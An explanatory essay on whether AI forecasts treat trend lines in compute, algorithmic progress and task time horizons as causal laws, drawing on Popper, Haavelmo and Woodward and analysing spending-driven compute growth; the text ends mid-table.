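# Treating trend lines as causal laws in AI forecasting

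## The trend lines behind AI forecasts

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence start from a trend line, a curve fitted to past values of some quantity over time, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Extrapolation means extending the curve beyond the last data point to predict future values. It requires no theory of how AI works, and it often works well over short periods. Forecasters who treat the trend line as a causal law also assume that steady past growth reflects some force that will carry progress forward whatever companies, governments and researchers choose to do.

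### Exponential growth and logarithmic charts

Nearly all of these lines describe exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. A quantity that starts at y₀ and grows by a factor g each year reaches y₀ × g^t after t years. On an ordinary chart, this curve looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical steps represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), the same curve becomes a straight line because log y = log y₀ + t × log g. The line's slope, log g, shows how fast the quantity grows. Each tenfold step is one order of magnitude, which forecasters shorten to OOM.

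Some sources quote growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. The conversion is:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A quantity that doubles every 7 months increases by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months by a factor of about 10. Over three years, the first is multiplied by 35 and the second by about 1,000.

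Logarithmic charts also make a trend line seem to fit the data better than it does. If the vertical axis spans six orders of magnitude, a data point that misses the line by a factor of two sits only 5% of the chart's height away from it.

### What the main lines measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated on November 5, training compute for the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth, since companies have also bought far more chips and run them for longer. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but that single rate obscures uneven growth. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar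 was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets a given amount of compute achieve more, is much harder to pin down because nobody observes it directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

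capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k they compared large and small models built to the same recipe. Whatever compute could not explain, they assigned to b. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The range around that estimate runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. The uncertainty comes from k, for which they had only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone implies about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone about 20x. Other summaries are hardly more precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a slower figure from 2024, a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months (about 2.7x a year) across 231 language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*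 (2026) gives 2x to 6x, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x. Even the name may be misleading, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, with new algorithms playing a smaller part.

The time horizon measures what models can do, while the others all measure what goes into them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating task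 length to the chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it can do any two-hour job. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were also new to each task, much like new hires, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

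The newest measurement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
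| Training compute, frontier language models | 5x | 5.2 months | 17 months | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic progress | about 6x (1x to 50x) | 4.6 months | 15 months | Ho and colleagues |
| 50% time horizon | about 10x | 3.6 months | 12 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

Forecasters often multiply training compute by a factor for algorithmic progress and call the product effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to tenfold a year. Multiplying Epoch AI's 5x by the central estimate from Ho and colleagues would give 30x. After three years, the first rate gives a factor of 1,000 and the second 27,000, though both come from defensible published numbers. The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves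 the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues assumed because they lacked the data to test it.

### From compute to a date

None of these lines contains a date for anything a reader is likely to care about, such as AI that can do a researcher's job. To get one, forecasters need a link from compute to performance, and scaling laws supply it. A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's error and what went into the model. In its simplest form:

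error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from past models (this b is unrelated to the one above). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−b). For example, if b were 0.05, the error would fall by about 11% each time. This relationship is also a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

A plotted scaling law looks just like a trend line, so it is easy to forget that its horizontal axis shows an input, such as model size, instead of time. Moving along the scaling curve requires someone to train a larger model, whereas time passes even if nobody builds a data center.

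The relation between compute and benchmark scores can change over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that models reach at each level of compute, then checked the estimates against later models. On four of six tasks, the old curve still fit well, with a coverage error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising with each generation of models.

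The chain to a date then has four links. Compute grows by a factor g each year. The scaling law turns compute into error. The forecaster picks a level of error, or of some other measure of ability, that counts as the threshold, and works out the compute C* that would reach it. Starting from today's compute C₀, the wait in years is:

t = log(C* / C₀) / log g

Suppose reaching the threshold takes 1,000 times today's compute. If compute grows 5x a year, that will take 4.3 years. If it grows 2.5x a year, it will take 7.5 years. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the growth rate of compute, which depends on how much companies spend and build.

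A trend over time can be the sum of other trends. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for about 0.27 of that (their k of 0.168 times the natural logarithm of 5), and better methods account for about 0.30. The total is close to 0.55 partly because the methods term is defined as whatever compute left unexplained. Still, if training compute stopped growing, the trend would lose nearly half its slope, and more than that if better methods themselves depend on having more compute.

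In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, forecast AI progress by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training compute rose by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and he judged that better algorithms had added another one to two orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.5 to 6. Over the same four years, by his comparison, the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

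He then extended the count to the end of 2027. Compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He thought two more orders of magnitude of compute very likely and three plausible, with one to three more from algorithms. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's first chapter, puts the total at three to six, with a best guess of about five, or a factor of 100,000. He reasoned that since a jump of roughly that size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, another could take them to the level of an expert. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

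The early steps are arithmetic on published estimates, and anyone can check them. The last step is an analogy with child development that rests on three models, and scaling laws don't measure ability in school grades. Aschenbrenner also relied on a third set of gains, which he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step before it answers. He thought these gains were about as important as the other two sets but admitted that they were hard to put on the same scale.

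### Three readings of one line

A line such as "training compute grows fivefold a year" can carry three quite different meanings.

A trend line can be a record of what happened between 2020 and 2026, and its accuracy can be checked against the data. Even a record involves some choice about the shape of the curve. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because linear and hyperbolic curves matched the data up to March 2025 much less well. It rejected the logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But METR points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. A good fit up to today therefore doesn't rule out a plateau later.

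A trend line can also be a conditional forecast that the trend will continue if present conditions persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that training runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if the trend continues. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers published by foxphilip in early 2026, starts from a horizon of 12 hours that doubles every 7 months. It projects that, if the trend holds, in 2028 models will manage tasks that take a person a week, followed by month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks in 2031. The same calculation with METR's November figures moves the year-long tasks up to 2029. Ho and colleagues call their own three-year projection naive because it leaves out the drivers of the trend. They say the trend could change if growth in compute slows or if AI speeds up AI research.

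Forecasts of this kind can be too low as easily as too high. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, of the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time gave a little under 20 hours, which the author raised to 24 in case the pace had picked up. Within about a month, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In November, METR reported 27 hours, above the year-end guess, though on a different set of tasks.

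Finally, people can read the line as a law, meaning that something about AI, or about technology in general, drives progress regardless of what anyone chooses. The three readings have different implications if the largest AI companies halve their training budgets. The line would still be an accurate record of the past. The conditional forecast would no longer apply, because its condition would not be met. Only someone who read the line as a law would still expect the next point to fall on it.

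Few forecasters explicitly argue that a trend line is a causal law. More often, they end up treating it as one when they leave out a condition their forecast depends on. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the post's full title, they drop that condition and write that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", and more people will see the title than the condition in parentheses.

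In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner sometimes treats the trend line as if it were a law and sometimes as the result of conditions that could end. He tells readers to "trust the trendline" and places the burden of proof on anyone who expects algorithmic improvement to halt. But he also attributes the growth in compute to enormous investment and warns that a shortage of training data could stall progress. In an addendum, he describes the whole scale-up as a set of one-time gains, with "a slow slog" to follow in the early 2030s, once spending reaches the limit of what companies and economies can afford.

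The dispute is over treating a trend line as a causal law, and over how easily people come to use a conditional forecast as though it were unconditional. Hardly anyone objects to the line as a record of past data, and a conditional forecast is open to ordinary argument about whether its condition will hold.

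## The difference between a trend and a causal law

People mistook trends for laws long before anyone forecast AI. The philosopher Karl Popper criticized this mistake in *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945. He argued that John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx, among others, wrongly believed that history follows laws of development that could be used to predict where society is heading.

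### Trends and their conditions

Popper distinguishes a law, which covers every case of some kind, past or future, from a trend, which describes a single stretch of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that laws support conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place"), while a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change.

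Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints a passage in which Popper illustrates causal explanation with a snapped thread. Explaining why the thread broke requires a law (threads of this kind break under any weight above one pound) and a fact about the case (someone hung two pounds on it). A trend also depends on both laws and initial conditions, and the conditions have to keep holding for the trend to continue. Popper calls it the "central mistake" to forget these conditions and believe in "absolute trends" that continue regardless. He takes an example from Marx, the growing accumulation of machines and other means of production, and notes that it would be unlikely to persist in a population that is shrinking fast.

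To avoid mistaking a trend for a law, Karl Popper suggested trying to imagine conditions under which a favorite trend would disappear. Such conditions are easy to imagine for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Investors could lose patience, or a war could shut the factories that make the chips.

Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses without attaching an "if" only because the solar system repeats itself and almost nothing outside disturbs it. Their laws are as conditional as any others, but the conditions are nearly certain to hold. The AI industry is not isolated from outside disturbances in this way, because it competes for capital and electricity.

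Popper also made a broader argument that would rule out much of AI forecasting if it worked. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on what people discover and no society can predict its own future discoveries. This probably proves less than he hoped. Nobody in 2020 could have written down the training methods of 2026, but a forecaster could have estimated how fast new methods would cut the compute needed, much as an insurer can estimate the number of car accidents next year without knowing who will crash. That estimate would itself rest on a trend that holds only under certain conditions. The philosopher Richard Hudelson challenged other parts of Popper's case in 1980, arguing that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible and that Marx had not confused them with trends. Even if Hudelson is right on both points, it is still a mistake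 to confuse a trend with a law.

### Relations that survive change

Popper's advice to look for a trend's conditions is not enough to determine which fitted relations depend on fragile conditions and which on sturdy ones. The economist Trygve Haavelmo took up that problem in the same years, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He imagined a series of speed tests of a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could yield a very accurate relation between gas pedal position and top speed, but that relation wouldn't explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy, because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have far more autonomy, because they still describe parts of the mechanism when other parts change.

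Economists draw a similar contrast between structural and reduced-form relations. A structural relation describes a mechanism, and economists expect it to hold when other parts of the system change. A reduced-form relation summarizes how quantities moved together without separating the causes.

A reduced-form relation can even point the wrong way. In one of Haavelmo's models, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit, and a higher interest rate discourages borrowing, which slows the rise. Now suppose that the banks, to protect themselves, raise the interest rate whenever lending outruns deposits. Then

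rise in prices = k × excess lending

rise in interest rate = c × excess lending

and dividing one by the other gives

rise in prices = (k / c) × rise in interest rate

Prices and interest rates go up together in the data, and a careless reader would conclude that banks can push prices up by raising rates, which is the opposite of how the model works. The last equation holds only while the banks keep to their habit. (Economists later developed this point into the Lucas critique.)

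Time trends produce the same problem in a purer form. Haavelmo showed that if two quantities each follow a regular path over time, one can always write the first as a function of the second, whether or not either affects the other. Take training compute that grows fivefold a year and a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Plotted against each other, they give a perfect fit:

time horizon = constant × compute^0.74

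The trend alone doesn't show that ten times the compute would make the horizon 5.5 times longer. The number of researchers, the amount of data and the quality of methods may all have grown independently of compute over the same years. Plotting the horizon against company headcount could produce an equally close fit.

Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its influence in a particular set of data. A factor that hardly varied in the data will seem not to matter, however powerful it is. If capital was plentiful throughout the period behind a trend line, the data don't show what scarcity would do. He thought economists were often misled in this way. The observed relations look simpler than theory suggests, so researchers discard the parts of the theory that would have explained a later break in the trend.

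### What happens under intervention

Haavelmo had no procedure for finding autonomous relations and called finding them an art. Later work on causation defined more precisely what to look for. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) defines an intervention on X as a change to X from outside that can affect Y only through X. Woodward calls a relation between X and Y invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on X, and counts only invariant relations as causal.

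His standard example is a barometer. Its reading drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone picks readings with a random number generator and nails the needle in place at each one, storms will come and go as before, so the intervention breaks the link between reading and storm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for this difference. P(storm | reading = low) is the chance of a storm given that one sees a low barometer reading, which is high. If someone forces the reading to be low, the chance of a storm is written P(storm | do(reading = low)), and it is the same as on any other day.

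Observational data often can't settle which relation is the causal one. An example from the encyclopedia shows why, here with AI quantities in place of its letters. Suppose that

compute = a × spending + u

capability = b × spending + c × compute + v

where u and v stand for everything else. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

capability = (b + a × c) × spending + w

where w combines the leftover terms. The pair of equations with compute in the second line and the pair without it imply exactly the same correlations. They disagree about what would happen if a government capped compute and spending stayed the same. According to the original pair, capability would fall. If the shorter equation were the true mechanism, the cap would make no difference.

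These ideas can be boiled down to three questions about any fitted relation:

1. What would one have to change to move the quantity?
2. Does the relation survive that change?
3. Over what range does it survive?

In Haavelmo's car example, the relation between pedal and speed holds reasonably well when a driver presses the pedal to change the speed. But it holds only under a narrow range of conditions. Woodward points out that a hill, a headwind or a set of clean spark plugs would disrupt it.

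### The calendar as a cause

A line plotted against time is not a causal law, because nobody can change the date. The closest thing a company can change is a model's release date, which is the horizontal axis of METR's chart of time horizons. Suppose a company finishes a model today and waits seven months to release it. The model's time horizon will stay the same during the wait, although on a line with a seven-month doubling time, a model released then should have twice the horizon of one released now.

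Progress over time must therefore come from things that change as time passes. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that the date axis combines several of these, namely compute, staff, data and capital investment, which have all been growing rapidly. If their growth rates change, the slope will probably change too, and their exponential growth becomes harder to sustain every year.

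Even so, Barak considers the slope of the line less uncertain than its level. Much of the doubt about time horizons concerns how closely benchmark tasks resemble real work. If messy real-world conditions cut every model's horizon to a fifth, the whole line would move down on a logarithmic chart, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is a good argument about measurement errors, but a change in the inputs could still change the slope, and the slope has in fact changed. Barak assumed a doubling time of six months for simplicity, while noting that it might be as short as three months based on recent models, which is closer to METR's latest figure.

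### Scaling laws and the training recipe

Scaling laws do better on the first question, because experimenters choose the inputs, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of text the model learns from. Experimenters can intervene on model size by training a small model and a large one on the same text, then compare the results.

Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that error falls smoothly but slowly as models grow. Toby Ord works through their numbers in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) and finds that halving the error, from 6 to 3, took about a million times more compute.

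Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, a company with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The usual formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace through the literature, is

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that no amount of scale removes. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Minimizing the error for a given compute budget C gives

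best N ∝ C^(β / (α + β))  and  best D ∝ C^(α / (α + β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and data should both grow with the square root of compute; otherwise, one should grow faster than the other. A modest error in the fitted exponents therefore leads to bad advice about how large a model to build and how much data to train it on.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and text should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla on roughly the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much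 text, and it performed better. Several of the best-known early language models, including GPT-3, had been too large for the amount of text their developers used.

The two teams disagreed even though both had run real experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite later work that traced the disagreement to details of method, including whether to count the parameters that convert words into numbers, how gradually to increase the size of the training steps at the start, and whether to adjust the training settings for each model size. These choices most distort the results for small models, which are the ones researchers extrapolate from.

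The correction meant that the compute used for GPT-3 or Gopher could have trained a better model, so anyone who had judged the value of compute from those models was too pessimistic. It also brought the expected shortage of training text much closer. If the world's usable text is ten times what the largest model uses today, and compute grows fivefold a year, companies would run out in five to six years under the 2020 rule but in less than three under the Chinchilla rule.

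A scaling law holds across changes in size and data, within the sizes tested, as long as the rest of the training recipe stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues measured how much the recipe matters by fitting scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and checking the predictions on models of up to 268 million. Counting the parameters in six different ways made little difference, but how thoroughly they searched for good training settings mattered. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

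That result implies that a scaling law describes the best performance a recipe can achieve, which an ordinary training run may not reach. It also conflicts slightly with the earlier explanation of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla, which partly attributed the gap to how parameters were counted. Even with careful tuning, extrapolation was not safe, because small errors in the fit still compounded at larger scales.

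New methods also shift the curve. Ord argues that they lower the compute needed for a given error by a constant factor without changing the steepness of the returns. If so, the exponent is the more stable part of a scaling law. But his claim is close to the assumption that Ho and colleagues could not test, so it is better treated as a working hypothesis.

### From error to performance on tasks

Most people want to know whether a model can answer questions or write software, and predicting this from the model's error at predicting text is the least reliable step in a forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as error fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically,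 or showed no trend.

The relation also depended on choices that seem unimportant. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their error on a common sample. On one question-answering test, switching that sample from ordinary web text to computer code reversed which training collection seemed better. Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three scaled differently in the two studies. On a test of common sense, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve.

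The 39% figure shows that forecasters can't assume a smooth relation will hold on a new task, but it doesn't show that larger models will disappoint. The paper counts a task as a failure if models improve on it along an S-shaped curve, because the early part of the curve gives little warning of the rise, but the models do still get better. In one of the reversals between studies, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of error. The paper also draws on just two projects, and in one of them the largest model had a billion parameters.

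*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes the relation between a model's error in training and its error on other tests. The choice of training data had the largest effect, and most other settings had little or none. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this result in their own work, reasoning that two models that learned from the same data and reach the same error should have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design.

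Models with equal error can perform equally well on a task even when the curve that links error to performance has a sudden jump. The relation is then stable under many interventions but still hard to extrapolate, because nobody can predict the jump from the flat part of the curve.

The dependence on data is the more serious problem for forecasting. The link from error to ability is least reliable when training data change, and companies change their data with each generation of models. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of what is called algorithmic progress. These changes in data may partly explain why the mathematics curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted kept shifting between generations.

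### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could object that a trend line is simply a law with a longer list of conditions, since every empirical law has conditions. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, breaks down when the molecules are close together. Scaling laws break down when the training recipe changes, and trend lines break down when funding runs out.

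Haavelmo and Woodward would both largely accept that the difference between a trend and a causal law is one of degree. Haavelmo called autonomy "a highly relative concept", since one can often derive a relation from a deeper one. Woodward ranks relations by the range of changes they survive. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some cases where it doesn't. On this ranking, a scaling law for language models is much closer to Haavelmo's example of the relation between a car's gas pedal and its speed, which can fail if the car or the road changes, than to the laws of thermodynamics.

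But Woodward also requires a causal relation to hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. Holding under other changes isn't enough, because even a coincidence does that. For example, the link between barometer readings and storms would hold under a change in China's leadership. A scaling law meets this requirement, though only for one recipe and a limited range of sizes, while a line plotted against the date does not, even with added conditions.

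Dates don't cause AI progress, but a forecaster can reasonably use them as shorthand for money, chips and researchers. The forecast then assumes both that companies will keep increasing these inputs at the same pace and that the inputs will keep producing the same gains. Either assumption could be false while the other is true, and the evidence for each is quite different.

A trend line can still forecast well. Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy from its persistence, which depends on what changes occur. A relation with little autonomy can last a long time if nothing disturbs it. Barak notes that income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine and the internet. Someone who extended that line would have done well for generations without knowing why growth was so steady. Haavelmo accepted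 the same point in his car example, where the chart of pedal positions might be all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed, at least until the road starts to climb.

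## Compute growth as a result of spending decisions

Training compute is the easiest of the trend lines to take apart, because companies buy it. The compute that goes into one model is the product of three quantities:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar × share given to one training run

Spending is what a company pays for computing over some period, whether it buys chips or rents them. Operations per dollar depends on the speed and price of the chips. The share is the fraction of that computing used to train a single model, while the rest goes to experiments and to serving customers.

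Growth rates multiply in the same way. Suppose compute for the largest training run grows 4.5x a year, a dollar buys 1.4x as many operations each year, and the share stays the same. Spending must then grow by 4.5 / 1.4, or about 3.2x a year. A company that pays $100 million for a training run today would pay about $1 billion in two years, $110 billion in six, and more than $1 trillion in eight.

If spending grows only 1.2x a year, compute grows by 1.2 × 1.4, or about 1.7x a year. Reaching 1,000 times today's compute would take 4.6 years at the first rate and about 13 years at the second, even though chips improve equally fast in both cases.

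In this example, spending accounts for more than three quarters of the line's slope on a logarithmic chart. Its share is slightly smaller in real data. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months because they used more and better chips. Epoch AI found that the cost of buying these systems doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.5x a year and cost grew 1.9x, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3x a year, and spending accounts for roughly 70% of the slope.

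*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of single training runs, at cloud rental prices, has grown 2.5x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1x to 3.1x. The 3.2x in the example is therefore a little higher than past growth.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it doesn't show how a change in one factor affects the others. A rush of orders can push up chip prices, which lowers operations per dollar. Over several years, the same orders can pay for new chip plants, which raises operations per dollar again. A forecaster who halves spending in the formula and leaves the other factors unchanged has assumed, probably without noticing, that chip sellers won't cut their prices.

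### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a post many people know as "AI and Compute", described the best-known compute trend that later met budget limits. OpenAI estimated that the compute behind prominent AI results grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Compute doubled every 3.4 months over that period, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Before 2012, the doubling time had been about two years.

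OpenAI attributed most of the growth in training compute to researchers who worked out how to run many chips at once and were prepared to pay for them. It said better chips had also helped, and it did not present the trend as a law. Between 2012 and 2014, most models in its data used one to eight chips. By 2016, the largest used 10 to 100, and newer techniques then raised the limit further. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually. But the largest training runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars, so it thought nobody should be confident of a halt in the short term.

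Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long the money could last. The largest experiments were growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in his arithmetic makes these times 7 to 9% too long, which hardly matters for the argument.)

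He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion a year, so he took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment. The trend would reach that sum in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as the United States once did on the Manhattan Project, could keep up for five to six years. Even if new hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper than expected, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

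Going from $10 million to $1 trillion takes five tenfold increases. At Carey's rates, those increases would take 5.6 to 7 years, so a single training run would have cost $1 trillion by about 2025. In the few years after Carey's analysis, some people who followed AI forecasting concluded that the trend had to end by then, and that an "AI winter" of falling investment would follow unless human-level AI came first. A 2019 post, *On AI and Compute*, estimated that the trend would last roughly another two and a half years. It also described the view of Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that AI could not keep advancing at its current pace if that pace depended on such increases in compute. One commenter replied that manufacturers would build more plants if buyers wanted enough chips.

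Lohn and Musser (2022) made the most detailed version of this calculation in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used Google's cloud prices and assumed that the compute used to train the largest models would keep doubling every 3.4 months. On that trend, training the largest model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026.

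Lohn and Musser then allowed for chips getting cheaper. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the line would cross US GDP in November 2026 instead of June; if it doubled every two years, the line would cross in May 2027. Cheaper chips would delay the crossing by less than a year at that growth rate, so continued growth depended almost entirely on whether someone would keep paying. They expected the line to break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected that it might already have broken.

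*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems and gives a doubling time of 4 to 9 months for training compute since about 2010. Small differences in doubling time have a large effect over several years. Doubling every 3.4 months for six years multiplies compute by more than two million, while doubling every 6 months multiplies it by about 4,000.

OpenAI's trend line also ended on an unusually large model, AlphaGo Zero, which by Carey's figures used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 3,640. That is one doubling, while a 3.4-month doubling time implies about nine. Lohn and Musser still described the old rate as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. The trend line they used implied a model more than five times as large by GPT-3's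 release date, but a miss of that size is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart.

Carey and the others were right that a 3.4-month doubling time could not last. Growth in training compute did not stop, but settled at around fivefold a year, which budgets could follow for much longer. Budgets were also far less fixed than they looked in 2018. Carey's $20 billion ceiling came from what Amazon and Google were then spending on all research. In 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute alone, although only part of that goes to any one training run. The ceiling was also a kind of extrapolation, because it assumed that companies would stay about as willing to spend as they were in 2018.

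### The argument from lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that uncertainty about returns is another reason to expect a slowdown, even without a fixed ceiling. Investors who believed in scaling could in principle pay for 1,000 times more compute at once. But that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more and might earn nothing, so they will probably scale up in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold, and check the revenue from each before paying for the next.

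Each step also takes longer than the last. Epoch AI defines lead time as the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, a company may need its own power plant and should expect to wait two to three years. At $300 billion, the world needs new chip plants, which take four to five years. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time.

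Compute growth slows as projects get bigger, because investors wait for results before they commit more money and bigger projects take longer to produce results. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2x a year. A straight extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for longer lead times moved the date to around 2035.

A rough calculation gives about the same delay. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2x increase is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each yearly round of investment takes four months longer than the one before. Over five rounds, the extra months are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, or 60 in total. The argument supports a delay more securely than it supports a particular length, because Epoch AI also thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would reduce the total to less than two years.

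Epoch AI named several ways around the problem. Companies could build data centers faster, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes a year or two. Investors might also find signs of future revenue before deployment. And because the argument applies to a company's total stock of compute, training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of the chips they already had.

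### What happened to capacity

So far, the leading companies have not slowed down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. OpenAI's spending was also set to triple in 2026, faster than the 2.2x in the lead-time argument.

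Growth rates for the industry depend a good deal on what one counts:

| Quantity | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024–2025 | about 4x |
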